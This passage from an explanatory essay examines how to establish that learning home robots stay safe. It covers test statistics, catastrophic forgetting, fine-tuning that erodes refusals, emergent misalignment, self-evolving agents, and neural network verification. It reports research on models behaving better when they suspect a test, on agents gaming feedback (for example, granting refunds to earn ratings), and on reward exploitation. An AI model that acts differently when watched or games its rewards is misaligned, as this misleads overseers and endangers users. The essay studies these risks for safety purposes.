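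The most critical systems would need far longer tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing ten copies at once would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing faults along the way does not help enough. For one program, they projected that the last fault to be removed would take 340,000 years to appear. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, a general safety standard that recommends statistical testing, recognises that such extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate.

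The home-robot target is 10,000 times less demanding than Butler and Finelli's example, so their main result does not rule it out. The bigger problem is that all these calculations assume a constant chance of failure. Butler and Finelli observe in a footnote that a system whose chance of failure changes would need even more testing, because testers would have to put it into the state it would have reached at each time of interest and test it there. For a learning robot, that means testing it as it will be after three months with a particular family, and nobody at the factory knows what state that will be.

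### A new version every week

Suppose the manufacturer sends a software update to its thousand robots every Monday, and we cannot assume that evidence about last week's software applies to this week's. The robots run for 1,000 × 168 = 168,000 hours before the next update. If they harm nobody in that time, the bound is 3 / 168,000, or about 1.8 harms per 100,000 hours. This is about 18 times the target, and it never improves because the count of hours restarts at zero each Monday.

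If each robot learns separately instead, a week without harm gives only 168 hours of evidence about the robot with the tea, and the upper bound on its rate of harm is about 1.8 per 100 hours. If the robot updates every night, each version runs for at most 24 hours.

| How the software changes | Clean hours for one version | Harm rate is below about |
|---|---|---|
| Never, after 125 days of testing 1,000 robots | 3,000,000 | 1 per million hours |
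| Weekly fleet update to 1,000 robots | 168,000 | 1.8 per 100,000 hours |
| Each robot updates itself weekly | 168 | 1.8 per 100 hours |
| Each robot updates itself nightly | 24 | 1 per 8 hours |

The last row means only that one day without an injury cannot by itself rule out a rate of one injury every eight hours. If the updates continue after sale, many of the test hours will come from ordinary use, and the families will in effect be the testers.

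### Carrying old evidence forward

Starting again from zero evidence after every update is too pessimistic in many cases. If an update only corrected the spelling of a message on the robot's screen, engineers would still keep months of evidence about its walking. They need a way to carry evidence from one version to the next, and they have to state their assumptions when they do.

The simplest assumption is that no update raised the harm rate. Every earlier version was then at least as dangerous as the present one, so all its clean hours can be counted as evidence of the present version's safety. With weekly updates, 18 clean weeks then give 3.02 million hours, and the fleet meets the target. But if even one update, say in week 12, made the robots more dangerous, the calculation is invalid.

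A weaker assumption is that the engineers have some confidence, but not certainty, that the new version is safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how much the conclusion drawn from a test depends on that starting confidence. They used Bayesian reasoning, which begins with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for some period without failing should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again. After 168,000 hours without failure, such an observer would give the fleet a 50% chance of another week without failure. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

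In an online discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one writer makes a related objection, that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. The writer argues that any developer would take many precautions, which already justify some confidence in the car, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds.

An engineer's prior belief is usually vague. The engineer may be fairly sure that the robot is very safe but unable to give a probability for every possible harm rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from what an expert can state: a claim and a degree of confidence in it. Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this idea. The engineer states only a few such beliefs, and the calculation fills in the rest of the prior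 in the way least favourable to the robot.

For example, suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the updated robot causes at most one harm per 10 million hours. They will not say anything about the other 10%. They want to be 95% confident that it meets the target of one per million. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits at exactly one per 10 million, and the remaining 10% sits just above one per million, where the robot misses the target but is still likely to get through a short test. Write a for one per 10 million and b for one per million. After n clean hours, their confidence that the robot meets the target is at least

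0.9e^(−an) / (0.9e^(−an) + 0.1e^(−bn))

With this prior belief, confidence reaches 95% after about 830,000 clean hours, which takes the thousand robots 35 days instead of 125. That is still too long for a weekly update. After one clean week, the engineers' confidence has risen from 90% to only 91.3%. If a robot learns separately from the others, a clean week raises confidence in it by about a thousandth of a percentage point, so practically all of that confidence has to come from what the engineers believed beforehand.

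The engineers could try to justify the 90% from their record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a process has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight safe updates out of eight would give 9/10, which is what the engineers need. But they cannot know that they have had eight successes. A success here is an update that kept the harm rate below one per 10 million hours, and testing one version to that standard takes 30 million hours without harm, or more than three years with a thousand robots.

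The formula also depends on each update resembling the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad correction can do. They note that in older kinds of engineering, a designer can replace one weak part, test the new part and infer that the whole machine has improved. That inference is much harder to justify when an update changes millions of parameters that affect everything the robot does. Clean hours alone cannot refute de Garis's third premise, that nobody can set bounds on the change. The engineers need separate evidence about what the update could have altered.

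### Homes unlike the test

All these calculations assume that the test resembles the homes where the robot will work. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Even 3 million failure-free hours in tidy flats are therefore weak evidence of how the robot will behave in a farmhouse with three dogs.

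Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services to AI developers, warns that a polished demonstration only shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, while a home may contain children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects in unpredictable combinations (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). Cass has a commercial reason to stress the need for more data, but is right about demonstrations.

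A manufacturer could reduce the problem by choosing test homes at random from its likely customers. But the robot could still be dangerous in some group of homes even if its average harm rate were low. Another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion makes this objection to relying on overall failure rates for cars. Suppose a tenth of the 3 million clean hours took place in homes with a toddler. The manufacturer then has only 300,000 hours of evidence for those homes, so the upper bound on the harm rate there is one per 100,000 hours, ten times the published figure.

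Some faults are so rare that no reasonable test would find them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. That is about 44 million hours, nearly 15 times as long as the 3-million-hour test. A fleet of 82,000 robots working four hours a day would run into each such fault nearly three times a year.

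Judgement tests have the same weakness, since somebody has to think of the situations or find them in records. The hospital reports behind ASIMOV describe injuries that mostly happened without a robot in the house. They would include a toddler who pulled a mug off a table, but probably not one who grabbed a robot's leg while the robot was pouring. Cui and colleagues generated their scenes artificially because dangerous events rarely appear in recordings of robots and would be unsafe to stage. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that existing tests of whether a robot acts prudently within its abilities leave out faults and disturbances that occur partway through a task.

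### Robots that recognise a test

The robot may also behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers have found that leading language models can distinguish test conversations from ordinary use considerably better than chance, though not perfectly. Some models have written, in their reasoning before answering, that they might be in a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they wrote this.

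It is unclear whether anyone has measured this in a robot, and the scores in ASIMOV-2.0 and EmbodiSafety do not cover it. There is some reason to expect it, because developers now build the reasoning part of a robot from general-purpose models. Gemini Robotics ER 2, for instance, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A robot could also recognize a factory test from many clues, such as a dummy in place of a child, a kitchen without crumbs, and an engineer standing by with a stop button.

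This matters even if the robot is not deceitful. If its training rewarded it for keeping well away from dummies, it might have learned to avoid dummies but not children. With or without deceit, the zero-failure bound does not hold, because it assumes that the harm rate is the same in the test as in the home. Running the test for longer would not help, because a robot that is always careful around dummies could pass 3 million hours, or 300 million, and still be careless around a child.

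This is most serious for the third sense of "friendly", which concerns the robot's goals. Testers can measure force directly, but they have to infer goals from behaviour. A robot that ranked quick delivery above the child's safety could behave perfectly whenever it detected a test. Manufacturers could check for this by comparing test records with records from ordinary use, but only after the robot has been in homes with children. If it passes dummies at a distance of one metre and real children at 60 centimetres, the factory's results have overstated its caution.

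## How later learning can undo safe behaviour

Even a robot that treats dummies and children exactly alike can become less careful through what it learns after it leaves the factory. This can happen in several ways. Researchers have measured most of them, but mainly in simulated kitchens and in language models that write text or computer code. Only a little of the evidence comes from physical robot arms, all in laboratories.

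### Forgetting an old skill

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same set of parameters. Training it on a new task adjusts those parameters to reduce errors on the new examples. Ordinary training does not check how this affects performance on older tasks, and the network may become much worse at them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a robot model retained earlier tasks as it learned new ones in simulated kitchens. The model was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, which turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. In the first of four phases, it trained on 65 basic tasks, such as opening a fridge or turning off a stove. In each later phase, it trained only on examples of 20 new, longer chores. After each phase, the researchers tested it on every task it had learned so far, with 30 attempts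 at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Latest training | Basic tasks | Chores of 2–3 steps | Chores of 4–5 steps | Chores of 6 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks | 41.5% | – | – | – |
| Chores of 2–3 steps | 13.9% | 24.5% | – | – |
| Chores of 4–5 steps | 13.9% | 4.8% | 11.3% | – |
| Chores of 6 or more steps | 10.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.3% |

The model lost two-thirds of its success on the basic tasks after the first update alone. This happened even though the longer chores kept it practising many of the same kinds of skill, such as picking things up and turning knobs. The researchers had frozen the parts of the model that process images and language, so the forgetting happened in the part that produces movements. A manufacturer that froze only its robot's perception would not have prevented it.

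This was a severe test, because the later phases included no old examples. The model was also far from reliable to begin with. A skill that a robot performs correctly 99.9% of the time might fade more slowly, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

A few skills matter more for safety than the average success rate does. In a separate experiment, Nasiriany and colleagues trained the same model on 18 basic tasks. It succeeded in 68.5% of attempts overall and switched on an electric kettle in 93%, but it turned off a stove burner in only 37%, which tied for the worst result. That low rate reflects the difficulty of the task, not forgetting. A home robot would probably rarely need to turn off a burner someone had left on, so it would get little practice. Losing this skill completely would lower its average over the 18 tasks by only about two points, and a three-point improvement on each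 of the other 17 would more than make up the difference. Nguyen and colleagues warn of such updates, which improve overall performance but remove a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety.

Testing each skill separately would help, but 30 attempts are too few to detect a moderate loss. A success rate of 37% means 11 successes out of 30, and chance alone could easily shift that rate by nine percentage points up or down.

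### Losing the habit of refusing

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, then train it to refuse harmful requests. Customers often fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the customer's examples are harmless.

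"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" tested models on 330 harmful instructions written for the study, with GPT-4 scoring each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned with one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, the share of its replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a smaller model, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training Llama-2 on questions about pictures instead raised it from 0% to 18.8%. Settings that made the model change faster generally weakened safety more.

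Another of their experiments is more worrying for a household. They wrote ten examples, none with harmful content, to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo that it was an "absolutely obedient agent". After the model had trained on them ten times, 87.3% of its replies to the harmful instructions received the worst score, compared with none before. They also addressed the model as an obedient agent during the test, so the effect might be weaker without that reminder of its training. But parents could quite easily teach a robot something similar by praising it whenever it obeys without arguing.

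These models date from 2023. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones and found that ordinary harmless fine-tuning did comparatively modest damage, but training a model to stop refusing harmless requests could also make it comply with harmful ones. A family might well give a robot this kind of training by correcting its excessive caution. The best model in EmbodiSafety held back from about half of the safe single-image tasks, and anyone who lived with such a robot would keep correcting it. It is unclear whether anyone has tested how such corrections affect a robot's caution in dangerous situations.

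Researchers also disagree about why refusals are so fragile. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that being helpful conflicts with being harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or only a small share of the parameters, so later training easily disturbs it. A model may also tend to revert to what it learned from the much larger body of text it was first trained on.

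### When results on language models apply to robots

In some robots, a language model plans the work and decides whether to go ahead, and a separate controller moves the arms and legs. If the planner stops refusing dangerous requests, the controller will carry them out, because it doesn't check whether they are safe.

In other robots, a single model turns images and an instruction directly into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations of robots at work. This fine-tuning teaches the model to move, but it could also weaken whatever caution the original model had.

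The results do not apply to parts of a robot that never refuse requests, such as a balance controller without a language model. The refusal tests also use obviously harmful requests, whereas the family only asks for tea. The danger comes from the child on the floor, whom the robot has to notice for itself. Refusal rates are therefore only indirect evidence about semantic hazards.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies more directly. They built pairs of simulated tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that require much the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it pushes an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They fine-tuned four policies on only the safe versions of ten pairs, and tested each policy early in training and again at the end. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they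 also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers found the same pattern in a physical Franka Panda arm controlled by π0, one of the four policies.

Early in training, these policies were safe mainly because they were too clumsy to complete either version of a task reliably. They later became more skilled, but their judgement did not improve, so the change in their behaviour does not reflect a loss of caution. The same could happen to a home robot that passed its factory tests partly because it could not yet lift a full kettle. Once it learns to lift one, those tests are of little use for predicting where it will pour.

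### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on bad examples from one narrow field can make it behave badly in others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. According to Gulati and Raval's summary in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), models fine-tuned only to write insecure computer code also expressed anti-human views, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in matters unrelated to code.

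Gulati and Raval looked for the same effect in Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads both images and text. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples, each pairing a photograph of a face with a question and a racist answer. Then they asked it 250 questions about unrelated pictures and 150 text-only questions. Another model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. On the picture questions, the average score rose from 1.4 before the training to 70.7 after it. On the text-only questions, it reached 41.2.

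The size of the change to the model also mattered. Gulati and Raval trained adapters, the small sets of extra parameters described earlier, in several sizes. With the smallest adapter, the model scored 39.1 on the picture questions but only 1.2 on the text questions, so a tester who used only written questions would have found almost nothing wrong. Tests of robot judgement that describe a scene in words could miss problems in the same way. The model also scored 39.1 on pictures when only a tenth of the examples were harmful. The paper gives the same figure and margin of error for both experiments, so one of them may be a mistake.

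Further training on harmless examples lowered the scores considerably but did not bring them all the way back.

An ordinary family would not give its robot 1,500 racist answers to learn from, but it might teach the robot narrower bad habits, such as telling callers that nobody is home or pushing the dog aside with its foot. Nobody knows whether habits this mild would spread to the rest of the robot's behaviour, and the experiments scored written answers, not movements. If the effect did carry over to robots, it would matter most for friendliness in the third sense, because the robot would keep its skills but seem to pursue worse goals in general.

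### Agents that change themselves

In all these experiments, people chose the training examples. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, instead studied software agents that improve by learning from their own work. In such an agent, a language model carries out tasks in several steps. The researchers call self-improvement that leads to harmful results "misevolution", and they looked for it in changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

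When an agent trains itself, its model changes, and this can make it less safe. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Every version tested was less safe after this training. In two models measured every ten steps over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, SEAgent, operates a computer and trains by practising tasks it has recently failed. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

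A model's behaviour can become less safe when its memory changes, even if its parameters stay the same. A coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of programming tasks and kept notes on strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of these requests on which it succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Freezing all of a robot's parameters therefore doesn't rule out this kind of change if the robot can still keep notes about its work.

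Agents can also write small programs, or tools, and save them for later. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but contained a security trap. Across eight language models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, and GPT-4o was the worst at 76%. Some of the tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agent used them without a check that the new situation required. Similarly, a robot might learn a routine for clearing a table that held only plates, and later use it on a table with a pan of hot oil.

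Agents did even worse with tools made by other people. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Of the six models tested, the one that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time. Neither tool experiment has a figure from before self-improvement, so the results show that agents often make or accept unsafe tools, but not that self-improvement made them more likely to do so.

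In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise coding work, using the model Qwen2.5-72B. The best workflow it found made three independent attempts at each task and combined them into a final answer. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step could favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

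Simple countermeasures helped only partly. For example, when the researchers told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%.

Most of these figures concern requests to write malicious software, which a home robot will seldom receive, so they apply to robots mainly by analogy. A robot's planner could use the same sort of language model, keep similar notes and reorganise its own steps, but we do not know how much less cautious the robot would become as a result.

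### A body model that no longer fits the body

Nguyen and colleagues add a fifth route that software agents do not have. The robot's body changes as joints wear, sensors drift and owners replace parts. If the robot's model of its body does not keep up, it will misjudge what its movements will do.

The robot with the tea, for instance, needed 0.75 metres to stop, including the 0.5 metres it travelled before it began to brake. Suppose wear halves its braking, so that it slows by only 1 metre per second every second. It then needs 0.5 + 1² / (2 × 1) = 1 metre. If its software still uses the old figure of 0.75 metres, the robot may leave itself 25 centimetres too little room and hit the child.

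A wrong body model can also cause errors in the checks meant to catch other mistakes. If the robot tests a new way of walking in simulation before using it, and the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, the result will be too favourable.

Nguyen and colleagues infer this danger and give no measured rate for it. It is the least documented of the five routes, but it is quite plausible because machines wear out. Unlike the other four, it can also affect a robot that never learns, and that robot has no means of correcting for worn brakes.

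### Rewarding speed over care

A learning procedure can work perfectly and still produce a dangerous robot if its reward leaves out something important.

The parents in our example reward speed over care without deciding to, by saying "that was quick!" when the tea arrives early and nothing when it arrives late. Suppose the robot can take a long way around the child or a shortcut close to her that saves 20 seconds. The praise for the shortcut is worth one extra point, and each trip by the shortcut has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spilling hot tea on her. If the long way has no such risk, the penalty for a spill would have to be more than 10,000 points before the long way scored better on average.

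Even if the parents set such a penalty, the robot might never learn from it. At five trips a day it makes 1,825 trips a year, and the chance that none of them ends in a spill is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,825 ≈ 0.83

In about five out of six homes like this one, the robot would take the shortcut for a year and receive only praise. In its experience, the shortcut would have been better every time. A robot that learns only from its own experience will therefore tend to underestimate rare accidents, however carefully someone has set the penalty.

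The nearest measured example is from Shao and colleagues, who gave seven leading language models a memory of past cases, each recording an agent's action and the feedback it received, followed by a new request. The 40 tests covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. On average, the models made an unsafe choice in 71.8% of the tests, repeating actions that had earned good feedback but now went against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical test, the user had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the memory, none of the models made an unsafe choice. The researchers wrote the past cases by hand to set up this conflict, so the rate does not measure how often such conflicts would arise in normal use.

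They also simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to its records, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A robot might likewise learn to take the shortcut after a single, unusually warm thank-you.

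A test at round 50 would have given no warning of this, which supports de Garis's view that people cannot predict what a learning machine will become, but not his stronger claim that nobody can set bounds on it. The company could have avoided any loss from the agent's new habit by requiring a person to approve every refund.

Robots that write their own rewards can make similar mistakes without the parents' input. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a method in which a model explains why the robot failed and turns the explanation into a new reward. The method's designers also have the robot imitate its successful attempts, because a policy can score well on the generated reward without doing the task properly. The survey gives no figures for how often this happens. Gulati and Raval mention earlier research in which models that learned to exploit rewards in seemingly harmless tasks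 went on to misbehave more widely. A badly set reward might therefore also lead to the broad effects that Betley and colleagues found.

### When learning makes a robot safer

The same methods can also limit or repair the damage, as when harmless examples partly repaired Gemma3-4B. When Qi and colleagues added ten examples of refusing harmful requests to the ten that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to be obedient, 13.0% of its replies received the worst score, compared with 87.3% without them. Chen and colleagues trained robot policies on equal parts demonstrations of refusing dangerous tasks and demonstrations of doing safe ones. When the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike, the policies relied on surface patterns. A robot trained this way might refuse to put a power bank on the stovetop it saw in training but not on one that looks like a worktop. Safety training can also make models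 too cautious, as it did with the two small models from EmbodiSafety that held back from most of the safe sequences.

Learning can also prevent falls. Nguyen and colleagues describe TTT-Parkour, a method in which a humanoid robot scans unfamiliar ground, builds a simulation of it and practises in the simulation before trying again. The process takes less than ten minutes, and the robot then crossed wedges, stakes and narrow beams where it had previously failed. A robot that could do the same for a new staircase would be safer around a child than one that kept walking as it did in the factory.

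The robot also needs to forget some things. If a technician replaces its gripper, the robot should stop using what it learned about the old one's strength. Nguyen and colleagues regard choosing what to keep as the harder problem. In this case, the robot has to discard its old estimate of how tightly it can hold a mug but remember that the mug may be hot.

Methods that keep new learning separate from old have generally preserved more of the old. LEGION and SkillsCrafter, described earlier, both did well on this measure, as did LOTUS, which stores each skill as a separate policy in a growing library. Nguyen and colleagues report that LOTUS reduced a measure of damage to earlier tasks from 24.0 to 11.0 on one simulated benchmark. Changing how a single model learns can also help. In LifeLong-RFT, the model generates its own actions and learns from a score for how well they match expert demonstrations,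 instead of simply copying the demonstrations. On simulated tasks from the same family, it scored 15.1 to 35.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a measure of success over the course of learning.

However, making only small changes to a model can limit what it learns. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained only a small adapter in GR00T N1.5, average success on their household tasks was 1.2%, compared with 20.0% after the usual fine-tuning. An adapter may therefore protect old skills partly because it learns so little. SkillsCrafter's results show that adapters don't always have this problem, but a manufacturer would have to measure both what its robot kept and what it learned.

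A change that is easy to reverse can still do a lot of harm while it is in place. The coding agent's notes coincided with a fall of 45 percentage points in its refusals. The notes were only text that anyone could delete, and deleting them should restore the original behaviour because the model itself had not changed. In a home, somebody would first have to notice that the robot had become less careful, and if accidents are rare, they might not notice until one happens.

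## Mathematical proofs about a learned controller

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can rule out even a fault that would appear once in a million trips, but only if its description of the robot is accurate and the requirement it proves is the right one.

### A controller with one weight

Suppose the robot with the tea uses a very simple controller when it approaches the child. The controller takes the distance to her in metres, d, multiplies it by a learned number, or weight, of 0.3, and sets the result as the speed in metres per second:

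v = 0.3 × d

The robot must never exceed 0.4 metres per second when she is within 1 metre. An engineer could test this at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres and would measure speeds of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.24 metres per second, but infinitely many distances would remain untested. To prove the requirement, the engineer works with the whole range at once. If the distance d is between 0 and 1 metre, the speed, 0.3 × d, is between 0 and 0.3 metres per second, which is below the limit.

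The proof holds only for sensor readings up to 1 metre. If a faulty sensor reports 2 metres when the child is half a metre away, the controller will command a speed of 0.6 metres per second. The requirement also limits only speed, so a robot that tips hot tea over the child while moving at 0.1 metres per second satisfies it.

Suppose the parents' praise for quick delivery raises the weight to 0.45. At 1 metre the robot moves at 0.45 metres per second, and it exceeds the limit at every distance above 0.4 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89 metres. It would still pass the engineer's three tests, with speeds of 0.09, 0.225 and 0.36 metres per second.

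The engineer can prevent this by treating the weight as a range too. For any weight from 0 to 0.4 and any distance from 0 to 1, the speed lies between 0 and 0.4. That single proof covers infinitely many controllers, so the robot can keep learning without anyone having to predict what it will learn, as long as its software keeps the weight within the range. If an update would raise the weight to 0.45, the software stores 0.4 instead. In this tiny case, de Garis's premise that nobody can set bounds on the change is false.

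### From one weight to a network

A real network has many weights, arranged in layers of simple units. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs about networks, passes ranges through these units much as the engineer did.

A network with two units can set a robot's permitted speed from d, its distance from a child in metres. The first unit outputs d. The second outputs d − 0.5 if the child is more than half a metre away, and 0 otherwise. The permitted speed in metres per second is 0.6 times the first output minus 0.6 times the second, so it rises with distance to 0.3 at half a metre and stays there.

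If d is between 0 and 1, the first unit's output is between 0 and 1 and the second unit's output is between 0 and 0.5. The highest speed these ranges allow is 0.6 × 1 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.6, which is over the limit, so the proof fails even though the network never exceeds 0.3. The calculation overestimates the speed because it combines the first unit's output at 1 metre with the second unit's output at half a metre or less, and the child can't be at both distances at once.

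A better verifier tracks how each output depends on d and splits the problem into two cases. When d is at most half a metre, the second unit outputs 0 and the speed is 0.6d, which is at most 0.3. When d is more than half a metre, the speed is 0.6d − 0.6(d − 0.5) = 0.3. The speed is under the limit in both cases, which together cover the whole range.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers combine these two techniques, called linear bound propagation and branch and bound. Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 such units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good bounds settle most of these cases in large groups, but a verifier may still run out of time before it finds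 either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input for which the network breaks the requirement.

### What current verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN won the July 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the requirement in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

One set of problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers as input. When researchers first verified these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each proof. A robot's speed or braking controller could plausibly be this small.

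The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. RoboBrain2.0-7B, the robot model that often went ahead with dangerous tasks in EmbodiSafety, has about 7 billion, roughly 50 times as many. The gap is larger for transformers, the type of network behind language models and the robot models built from them. The competition's main transformer problems use networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

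The ranges these proofs cover are often tiny too. One set of problems involves recognising objects indoors when a robot's camera moves slightly, in some cases by no more than a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot walking at 1 metre per second covers that distance in 10 millionths of a second. A manufacturer would need an enormous number of such proofs to cover one walk across the living room, and they would show only that the robot keeps giving an object the same name.

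Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to give the same answer when the pixels change slightly. One classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images the verifier could prove that no permitted change would alter the answer. When the permitted changes were four times as large, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

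Most of these problems concern a single output from the network. To prove that a robot stays safe throughout a delivery, engineers must also account for how each movement changes the robot's situation, using tools such as barrier functions. The competition includes some problems of this kind, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and situations described by two to six numbers. Describing a humanoid's situation would take many more numbers, because it has dozens of joints.

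Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each verifier to output its proofs so that another program can check them.

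### Reusing a proof after an update

The manufacturer could run the verifier again after each update. A thousand robots that each update once a day would produce 365,000 versions a year. If each proof took 116 seconds, checking one requirement for every version would take about 490 days of computer time, so two computers could keep up. That is practical for a small controller, but larger networks and longer lists of requirements would take far more computer time.

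*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that reuses the tree of cases from the previous network's proof. It removes or changes the less useful splits, then tries the resulting tree on the new network. In the two-unit example, the hard part was finding the split at half a metre. Suppose an update changes the first 0.6 to 0.62. With the same split, the speed is at most 0.31 in the nearer case. In the farther case it is 0.02d + 0.3, which is at most 0.32. The requirement still holds, and the verifier did not have to search for a split.

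This method requires both networks to have the same architecture, so it would not apply directly when a robot gains a new module. It also saves less work when an update changes the network so much that the old cases no longer help. Sometimes the requirement changes while the network stays the same, as when a family wants a lower speed limit for a robot that has stopped learning. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier for this situation. It stores combinations of cases that it has already ruled out and reuses them for the new requirement when that is logically valid.

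If the weights stay inside a proven range, as in the one-weight controller, updates need no new proof. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues developed this idea for networks with many weights in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). Their method tries to make the permitted region as large as possible while checking a bound on the worst performance inside it. Training can then use any data and procedure, as long as the software moves the resulting weights back into the region.

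Finding the largest possible region exactly is too hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use simpler shapes, such as a box that gives each weight its own range. These shapes can exclude safe updates, even with only two weights. Suppose the speed is w × d + b, where neither weight is negative, and the speed limit holds if w + b is at most 0.4. One suitable box allows w up to 0.3 and b up to 0.1. An update to w = 0.35 and b = 0.02 would be safe, since they add up to 0.37, but it lies outside the box, so the software would reduce w to 0.3. A different box would allow this update but forbid others. The researchers therefore compute several regions, and can favour changes that later tasks are likely to need.

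If the robot has several skills to protect, its weights must stay where the regions for all those skills overlap. For example, if the robot must also be able to back away from the child at 0.2 metres per second from a metre away, the single weight has to stay between 0.2 and 0.4. Each new requirement can only shrink the overlap, which may eventually become too small for the robot to learn what the family wants.

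The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the toy controller, because it limits only the average error on an earlier task, while the toy proof covers every distance. A robot could keep its average error below 1% and still make all its mistakes near toddlers. The method also estimates that average from a sample of data, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on image recognition, hate speech classification and adaptation to new languages, but not on a robot. They found that it prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without guarantees.

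*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to policies that learn by reinforcement. The method collects demonstrations of safe behaviour on an original task and computes a range for each weight, so that any policy with all its weights in range meets the safety requirement for that task. The policy then learns a new task, and the software clips each weight back into its range after every learning step. The proof covers only the original task, so a robot that learned ironing this way would keep its proven behaviour around the child while carrying mugs, but would have no proof about the hot iron.

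### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

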